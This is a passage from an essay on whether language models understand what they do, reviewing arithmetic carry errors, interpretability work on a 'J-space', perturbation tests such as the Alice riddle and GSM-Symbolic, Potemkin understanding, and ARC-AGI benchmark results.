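where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, $r_2$ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. Take the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136. The columns to its right add up to 14 and 11, so $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole part, 1, which added to 1 + 3 + 1 gives 6.

If the model's estimate of 1.51 is slightly off, the carry is still 1. If the true value is 1.98, a small error upwards turns it into 2. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\delta$ be the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point. The chance of a wrong carry is then

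$$P(\text{error})=Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds $x$. The model's mistakes followed this formula fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.80) with $\sigma$ at about 0.05. At 1.98, that means an error about a third of the time, and at 1.51 practically never. Wen and colleagues also pushed the activations towards a higher or lower carry. The digit changed as expected, and cases that were already near the threshold needed a smaller push.

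This supports Chollet more than the results on small numbers do. A carry jumps from 1 to 2, and a network that approximates the jump with a smooth quantity will be unreliable near it but add correctly elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues tried to repair the mistakes by using probes to read the column sum and the carry from the activations, then replacing the model's digit when it fitted neither. The share of correct digits rose from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent. It rose to 96 per cent when they supplied the true carry, so the column sums inside the model are mostly right. The best version of their method repaired only 30 per cent of the mistakes. They conclude that the model still contains the correct information when it makes a mistake, but their results show this for only some mistakes.

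Larger models made similar errors. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models from 2025 and earlier pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for only their sum. All the models got worse as the numbers got longer. In many of the wrong answers, the model had carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. In others, it had lined up the digits of the two numbers wrongly. These two kinds of mistake accounted for 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63 per cent of GPT-5's and 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens contain three digits each.

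The wrong carries looked like independent errors. If each close call goes wrong with probability $p$, a sum with $n$ of them comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a sum with ten close calls has an 82 per cent chance of being correct. A system that guessed or pieced together remembered sums would have no reason to fail in exactly this way, so the errors suggest that the models carry out a real procedure unreliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer of these errors when it could write and run a short program.

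### Steps on the way to an answer

Many questions require more than one step, and a model that answers immediately has to take the earlier steps internally. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, which follows how features in one layer contribute to features in later ones. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model forms a representation of Texas before it reaches Austin, which explains the switch to Sacramento that Šekrst and Geld describe. *J-Space* (2026) recounts that the same work also traced how the model plans rhymes in poetry.

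Circuit tracing requires researchers to identify the features first. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a quicker way to look for intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). It improves on the logit lens, which works badly in early layers because later layers don't only add to the vector but also change how it encodes things. The new lens corrects for this with a matrix for each layer $\ell$:

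$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a table of rates. It gives the change in each number of the final vector at position $t'$ for a tiny change in each number of the layer's vector at position $t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over a thousand texts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The researchers multiply an activation by this matrix and score the result against the vocabulary as usual:

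$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ contains the vectors of all the tokens, and "norm" is the usual rescaling. In the toy model that completed the sentence about France, "Paris" had the vector (0, 1) and "a" had (1, 0). Suppose later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) on average. The logit lens would decode an early vector of (1, 0) as "a", but the Jacobian lens would decode it as "Paris".

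Averaging over many texts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, and leaves out effects specific to one sentence. *J-Space* applies both lenses to an open model, Gemma 3 4B, given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears among the logit lens's top words only after layer 26.

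### Swapping and suppressing

The lens gives each token a direction in every layer, and Gurnee and colleagues then used these directions to swap concepts. They exchanged an activation's amounts along two tokens' directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but when they swapped "spider" for "ant", the completion changed to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions with random swaps, the answer changed to the predicted one 70 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

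Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answers did, by about 17 per cent of its depth. This suggests that the swap did not simply insert the new answer, as it would if the direction for "spider" also contained a little of "8". Another experiment used a couplet whose first line was "The soldier marched into the night". Claude planned to end the second line with "fight" and wrote "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the planned "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

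The researchers also replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in several sentences, and Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. These changes fit the new country, as Yetman's criterion for a representation requires. The method was less reliable across countries, months, animals and number words, where 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other format, perhaps by placing them on circles.

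Usually only about 25 of the lens's directions are noticeably active at once. The researchers call the set of vectors that can be built from so few directions the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations but has a much larger share of the influence. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, but in only 6 per cent when the J-space part was held fixed.

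Some of this contrast probably comes from the method, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on the model's words. Those directions should change its answers more than the rest of the representation does. The most interesting result is that they matter for some tasks and not for others, which the selection doesn't guarantee. Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

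They also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero, and performance on translation, summaries and analogies dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. But performance hardly fell on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment judgements and finding answers in a given passage. A model can therefore do well on a multiple-choice exam without much of what it needs to combine two facts. Performance on mathematical word problems fell less when Claude wrote out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced the internal ones.

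The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it works poorly for concepts that take several words to express. It can also miss whatever a model represents in a form that isn't ready to be put into words. A word's absence from the lens's output is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

### What a model can report

The J-space is inspired by the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that the brain makes a few selected contents available to many specialised processes at once. Two of the theory's main proponents, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026), welcome the parallel in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* but list many differences. The estimated 25 active concepts far exceed the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, although many of the 25 are near-duplicates.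 Claude also lacks a body and any lasting memory of its conversations. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues say they are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace, and very uncertain whether language models have any experience. This gives little reason to think Claude has experiential understanding. The parallel is relevant to functional understanding because a piece of information can be available to many operations or to only one.

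Dehaene and Naccache connect this with an earlier result from circuit tracing. When a model adds two numbers and then explains how, its explanation "has little to do with how it actually attained the result". They point out that people also make up accounts of their own mental processes, and that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it understands addition. The model could understand addition and still describe its method wrongly, or it could give a textbook explanation that it learned separately from the sums.

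### Rules and shortcuts side by side

Beckmann and Queloz offer a framework for findings like these, with three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature unifies the many ways a thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects features into facts and tracks changes, and Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a small example. Principled understanding requires a compact circuit rather than a collection of memorised facts. The network that learned to add by turning is the clearest case, and Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become simpler inside when they move from memorised facts to such a circuit.

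They think the higher tiers coexist with cruder mechanisms. A model can contain memorised passages, shallow correlations and general rules, and use several of them at once, so they ask which mechanism handles a given task rather than which tier language models as a class belong to. This fits the evidence on arithmetic well. Llama 3.1 8B adds 8 and 6 by a general method but then often gets the conversion to a month wrong. This mix of mechanisms also makes models harder to trust, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

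One can object that having a compact mechanism is not the same as grasping the principle. A mechanical calculator has a compact mechanism for addition and carries more reliably than Qwen3-4B, but few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found the rule by itself, whereas engineers gave it to the calculator, but it's not obvious why the rule's origin should matter. A better reply is that the calculator's mechanism connects with nothing else. Llama uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, whereas a calculator needs a person to translate questions about months, weekdays or hours into sums. By that standard, though, Llama's failure with explicit remainders counts against it, since anyone who grasps why 14 leads to February should be able to subtract 12 from 14. The third tier would be more convincing if it also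 required the rule to be available wherever it applies.

One can also dispute the framework's starting point, that to understand is to grasp connections. Searle could accept every circuit in this research and still deny that the model understands anything, because he wasn't asking about connections between internal states. Bender and Koller could do the same, since a circuit for addition doesn't give the word "coconut" anything to refer to.

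They think that using such different mechanisms in parallel sets models apart from human thinking. But people mix methods too. Someone may know 7 + 8 by heart, add 99 by adding 100 and taking away 1, and use pencil and paper for anything longer. Models and people may differ more in what happens when two methods disagree. A person who notices that a remembered answer doesn't fit the written sum can go back and check. In Qwen3-4B, the column sum and the carry sometimes contradicted the digit that the model was about to write, and Wen and colleagues had to use probes to catch the mistake.

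## Tests that change the question to separate understanding from recall

Researchers have traced how a model gets its answer for a few simple tasks. For everything else, they have to judge from the model's behaviour. To tell whether it worked out an answer or remembered it, they usually take a question it can answer and change it slightly.

Some small changes to a problem, such as renaming the people in it, leave the right answer the same, while others that look just as small alter it. A model that understands the problem should keep its answer after the first kind of change and correct it after the second. If Chollet is right that networks only interpolate between examples, a model should do badly on the second kind, because the most similar question in its training data has a different answer.

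### Alice's brothers and other school problems

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have? The girls in the family are Alice and her six sisters, so the answer is seven. If Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, each brother has $M+1$ sisters, regardless of $N$. It is easy to forget Alice and answer six.

According to *Deep Learning with Python*, language models usually get this riddle right with numbers that are common online, such as three brothers and two sisters, but soon go wrong with others. Three and two are a poor choice for a test because the right answer is three, which someone could also get by repeating the first number in the riddle.

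Marianna Nezhurina, Jenia Jitsev and colleagues made the riddle famous in 2024. They varied its numbers and wording and asked each version many times. GPT-4o was right about 65 per cent of the time and Claude 3 Opus about 43 per cent. Most other models did far worse, and scores varied widely between pairs of numbers. These are poor results for a problem most adults can solve, but 65 per cent is hard to explain as recall of one stored answer, and it seems more likely that GPT-4o was using a procedure that often fails.

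In the same year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar but larger test, *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic problems, into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Some scores fell by several points, which suggests that the original problems were in those models' training data. But GPT-4o, the best model of the time, showed no measurable drop. Its score went from 95 per cent to 94.9, and on 100 questions the score of a model with a true accuracy of 95 per cent varies by about two points by chance.

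Accuracy fell more when the researchers made a second change, adding a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. The drop in accuracy was 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and about 65 points for the worst-affected model.

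A model that subtracts small kiwis may still know what a kiwi is. Nearly every number in a school problem is there to be used, and children also learn to use them all. Around 1980, French researchers told primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. More than three-quarters of them worked out an age from the animals. The pupils knew what sheep and captains are, but they misjudged the kind of question they were being asked.

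All these scores come from models from 2024 or earlier. Since then, models have done well on new problems that are much harder. Keller and Eisenmann mention that models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new each year. The same models may still slip on an easy riddle. *Deep Learning with Python* argues that only a problem's familiarity matters, not its difficulty. The textbook also says that companies employ over 25,000 people to review failures and supply better answers, so models soon answer a famous trick question correctly without any improvement in the underlying ability. That is a good reason to distrust a current model's success on the Alice riddle, but it doesn't explain success on olympiad problems that nobody had seen.

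### What goes wrong when the wording changes

Lack of understanding is only one possible explanation for a failure on a changed question. Psychologists use "false belief" tasks to test whether children can track what others believe. In one, a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so should believe it contains chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written tasks of this sort as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that GPT-3.5, an earlier model, often passed the original task and then failed when the bag was transparent. It still predicted that a person who could see the popcorn would believe the bag contained chocolate.

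Ullman concluded that the models probably had no grasp of other minds. Later researchers looked for the source of the mistakes and found that many disappeared when they spelled out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. So the models could often work out what a person believes from what that person sees, but hadn't connected "transparent" with seeing. This is still a failure of understanding, but it concerns transparent bags, whereas the original result had been taken to show a failure to understand beliefs.

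Another small change is to reverse a fact. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about a large set of celebrities and their parents. Given a celebrity, such as Tom Cruise, it named the parent in 79 per cent of cases. Given the parent, such as Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it named the celebrity in only 33 per cent. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models reverse such facts without difficulty when the prompt supplies them. The model does understand that if Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother, he is her son, but training stored the fact in a form it can look up in only one direction. People have milder versions of this problem, such as difficulty reciting the alphabet backwards.

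The probability of the answer also affects accuracy, even when it shouldn't. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, though the rule was the same in both cases. Van Duijn and colleagues concede that expectations also mislead human readers, which is why we overlook typos, but they consider this gap far larger than robust understanding would allow. That seems right for GPT-4 and ciphers. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its working, later did much better on such tasks, although it still did better when the answer was likely.

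More recent models can fail by accepting incomplete definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which models had to judge definitions that researchers had deliberately made faulty. Every model accepted the same 69 faulty definitions, 62 of which were missing a part. One defined "conversational" as describing a system whose interaction resembles a human dialogue, but left out who is interacting, so it would also cover two machines exchanging messages. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. The researchers note that people would also find these omissions hard to spot, and suggest that models with broad knowledge miss them because they fill in the missing part. If so, these mistakes don't come from ignorance of the terms.

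### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) compares two abilities one would expect to go together, explaining a concept and using it, whereas the tests so far change a question and compare the answers. In the opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. Asked whether the word rhymes, it answers no. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers. They name it after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like houses.

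Their theory starts from the question of why exams work for people. No exam can test a student on every possible haiku, but a few questions are enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each text as valid or invalid, $f^*$ is the correct one, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people may have. A set of questions $S$ is a *keystone* if it is the smallest set for which

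$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*\qquad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal{F}_h$$

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any three-line poem. Two poems then form a keystone. The first group would reject a genuine haiku, and the second would accept a three-line poem with four syllables in each line, so anyone who judges both poems correctly must understand haikus. A model that judges every poem correctly unless it mentions a frog would also pass, assuming neither poem mentions one, but it wouldn't have the right concept. A model has potemkin understanding when it answers every question in a keystone correctly although its interpretation of the concept, $f$, differs from the correct one, $f^*$. Exams designed for people are therefore valid tests of models' understanding only if models misunderstand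 concepts in the same ways people do.

To measure this, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined by saying whether something was an example (classifying), producing an example that met certain conditions (generating), and altering or completing one so that it did or didn't qualify (editing). Economics students wrote the game theory examples, behavioural scientists labelled the psychology ones, and some of the literary ones came from recent poetry competitions.

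The published rates for classifying are doubled, so that 1 stands for guessing. The table turns them back into the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
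| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers by doubling them. It halves the numbers in all three columns, but the original caption mentions doubling only for classifying. The complaint is fair for that column, where "0.55" looks as if most answers were wrong but means that just over a quarter were.

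The reply mainly objects to the assumption about people. Students do memorise definitions and then fail to apply them, and the researchers never gave the tasks to any students. Instead, they offer examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. There is plenty of evidence against the assumption as a general rule. The physicist Eric Mazur found that Harvard students who could solve standard mechanics problems did badly on simple questions about the same laws in everyday language. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things".

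Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge part of this, saying that we might not trust a student's grasp of the quadratic formula until we had seen the student apply it a few times. So they also simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions. This is the most worrying result in the paper, because a person who defines slant rhyme and then correctly judges several pairs of words will usually manage the next ones. The lack of a human score for comparison weakens the result, particularly for psychology, where the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum for people who wonder whether they are overreacting. Two sensible readers could easily disagree about whether such a post shows a particular bias.

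Under the theory, a model misunderstands a concept if its interpretation differs from the correct one for even a single text. By that standard, no one understands anything very complicated, since everyone slips occasionally. The theory also assumes that a model has an interpretation, one function that assigns each text a fixed verdict, but the researchers' next experiment shows that some models don't. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate conversation, whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 30 per cent. The rate was about 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, but only 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and under 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini. Much of this incoherence seems to go away when a model can reason before it answers.

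A last, automatic test gave a different result. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote new questions on the same concept, answered them, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and then marked the answers. For example, Claude wrote a question about two people, A and B, where A's father's grandfather and B's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that A and B were third cousins, then marked that answer wrong. Models' marks were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, and the reasoning models did no better than the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't count cases where a model gets a question wrong and then approves its answer. That would follow if every disagreement came from a faulty concept, but some may be slips, since people who know exactly what a cousin is can still miscount generations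 in a family tree.

Despite these objections, a correct definition is still poor evidence of anything beyond recall. A model has read thousands of definitions of a sonnet and could repeat one from memory, and the models tested were much worse at using concepts than at defining them. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates shouldn't be read as those of current models.

### The Illusion of Thinking

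In June 2025, several of the Apple researchers who made *GSM-Symbolic* published *The Illusion of Thinking*. This time they avoided leaked test questions by using puzzles that can be made harder step by step without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves, so five discs take 31 moves and ten take 1,023.

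Reasoning models solved the small versions of the puzzles, but the abstract reports "a complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities". The models also wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles than on slightly easier ones, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the paper was a more thorough example of the trick questions that expose failings in language models. Many others read it as proof that the models do not reason.

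Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs of travellers with a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models as failing for not finding one. Models also had to write out every move. A tower of 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which would need about 330,000 tokens at roughly ten tokens a move, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, they wrote it without trouble. In a later commentary, a model that could only write text answered that a puzzle was impossible, but solved it once it had tools.

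These criticisms don't fully explain the failures. Models also failed with ten discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. Lawsen's program is a common exercise in programming courses, so a model could write it from memory.

The failure at ten discs has a duller explanation, the same one that fits the wrong carries in long sums. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

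$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p=0.999$, the chance of getting every move right is 97 per cent for five discs, 77 per cent for eight, 36 per cent for ten and practically zero for 15. A small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse because the length of the solution doubles with each disc. It would also explain why supplying the method makes no difference, since the errors occur in carrying it out. Most people would lose their place well before move 1,023, and we wouldn't infer that they don't understand the puzzle. The error rate doesn't explain why the amount of working shrinks. Models may cut their working short when the list of moves is likely to be too long.

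These objections don't affect one of the paper's comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed on river crossings with three pairs of travellers, which can be solved in 11. Neither the token limit nor accumulated slips can explain why the shorter puzzle was harder, so this finding is better supported than the one that made the headlines, though narrower. The researchers suggest that the tower is common on the internet and the larger river crossings are rare, as Chollet would expect.

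### Chollet's puzzles, from grids to games

Since any published question can end up in training data, the cleanest test would use problems that are new to everybody. Chollet has been building such tests since 2019. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he says that a teacher can use a brand-new problem to tell a student who understands the subject from one who has memorised three years of exam papers.

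Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for instance by making every area enclosed by green squares yellow. The solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes little knowledge beyond ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. No model did well on them for five years, until OpenAI's o3. In a New York University study, the average person solved 64 per cent of a public set of these puzzles, a lower share than o3 solved of a non-public set.

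ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have rules that combine several steps or depend on context. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, though the average participant got only 60 per cent. Reasoning models at first scored a few per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score in that year's public competition as 24 per cent, at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 per cent on puzzles kept secret, and that three other teams also passed 85 per cent.

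Competition entries run offline on modest hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard using an open language model. Several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle. Each writes a program meant to turn the first grid of every example pair into the second, runs it, and corrects it if the result is wrong. Another copy then inspects and revises the solutions. This is hard to describe as retrieving the answer to a similar puzzle, since the program has to reproduce the examples exactly.

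The third version, launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the format and scoring in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player gets only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, without instructions, and must discover even what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A model that finished every game but took many more actions than people did would score well below 100, so a score of 60 does not mean that a model solved 60 per cent of the games.

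At launch, the best verified score was 0.51 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, says that people can solve all the games. The table shows how the best models have since done on private games. The last column gives results with software from the model's developer that preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

| Model | Date reported (2026) | Standard set-up | With reasoning preserved |
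|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down the workings of each game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves.

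The gap between the last two columns repeats the lesson of the Apple dispute. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the conversation grew. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, and with the two settings Sol completed all six. Zeng and colleagues went further and built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13 to 95 per cent with no change to its parameters. (They reran games with low scores at a higher setting and kept the better result, which flatters the figure a little.)

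A person who forgot after every move why they had made it would also do badly at these games, and we would blame the forgetting. But one can also argue that memory is part of what a mind needs, and that a model which depends on other software for it is incomplete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes a model from the system built around it and notes that one model can support systems with quite different abilities. Any claim about understanding in ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to specify whether it is about the model or the system. The low July scores accurately described how a model performed in a particular set-up, but they were badly misleading as evidence of what the model could work out from what it had seen.

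### What a new puzzle can show

Memorisation of the secret games can't explain the high scores because, as ARC Prize (2026) says, nobody can memorise games that have never been released. But a developer can make thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them, just as a student can practise for an exam without seeing the paper. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a grid puzzle, used the benchmark's own number code for colours, which its instructions hadn't mentioned. The model must have been trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

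Practice alone can earn even a small network a moderate score on grid puzzles. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, more than the previous year's winner. A network that small has almost no general knowledge, so a moderate score on these puzzles is weak evidence of a general ability to cope with the unfamiliar. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are stronger evidence, because each game has its own hidden rules and goal, which no amount of practice reveals in advance. People bring practice to these games too, since anyone who has played video games will try the arrow keys and look for a door.

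Chollet writes in his 2025 textbook that models cannot, on their own, put together new programs for substantially new situations, and that a model is "helpless" when faced with something that has no direct equivalent in its training data. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of games it had never played and wrote them down in its own notation. Chollet could reply that the model was not working on its own, since the best systems let a model try things, keep notes and run code. As with o3, the claim would then hold only for a single pass through the network, and almost nobody uses a language model that way any more.

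His foundation's own conclusion is about intelligence more than understanding. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and uses each version of the test to measure how far AI still falls short. ARC Prize (2025) still held that closing this gap would require new ideas. According to Faisal, the foundation thinks ARC-AGI-2 has little use left as a test and plans a fourth version for early 2027, aimed at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. The organisers also think recent mathematical proofs by AI show the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

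Replacing a test once models pass it is reasonable if the purpose is to find out what they still can't do, but it changes what a failure would mean. In 2017, Chollet's examples of what a chain of geometric transformations couldn't do were things that ordinary engineers and programmers do, and failing at them looked like a failure to understand. Most people rarely invent a new idea, even in subjects they know well. A physics teacher can understand relativity thoroughly without having been able to think of it, so a low score on the fourth version would be weak evidence of whether a model understands the ideas it already has.

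## Comparisons with human judgements and brain activity

Researchers can also compare a model with people instead of marking its answers right or wrong. They ask both the same questions about many words and check whether the answers treat the same words as similar. They can also check whether words that produce similar activations in the model produce similar patterns in recordings of people's brain activity.

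### Pasta, noodles and roses

A brain scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and nobody knows which voxel, if any, corresponds to which number in a model's vector. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by measuring the distances between representations of different words within each system, then comparing only those distances.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, explain it with three words. Pasta and roses both smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles because of how it looks and tastes. Suppose a person and two models rate each word from 0 to 5, first for smell and then for taste (the numbers are invented):

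| | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | (3, 5) | (1, 3) | (3, 5) |
| Noodles | (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Roses | (5, 0) | (2, 1) | (5, 4) |
| Distance from pasta to noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Distance from noodles to roses | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Distance from pasta to roses | 5.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The usual next step is to rank the distances in each column and calculate Spearman's correlation,

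$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Model A puts the pairs in the same order as the person, so it scores 1. Model B reverses the order and scores −1, even though it agrees exactly with the person about pasta. Model A gets a perfect score despite thinking that roses barely smell. The method measures the arrangement of the words, so researchers usually compare the ratings themselves as well.

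### Where ratings agree and where they don't

Xu and colleagues used about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated. Seven ratings, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, had no direct link to the senses. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a thing through actions of the hand or torso. Four models from OpenAI and Google rated the words under matching instructions.

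People disagree about such things, so the researchers compared how much each model agreed with individual people to how much people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of ratings for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Kind of rating | PaLM | Gemini | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to the senses (7) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
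| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Each person's ratings include idiosyncrasies and mistakes, so someone who always gave the average answer would agree with most people more closely than they agree with each other. GPT-4 reached this higher level of agreement when rating how pleasant words are. But giving average answers would also have helped with the ratings for smell and the torso, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse on those.

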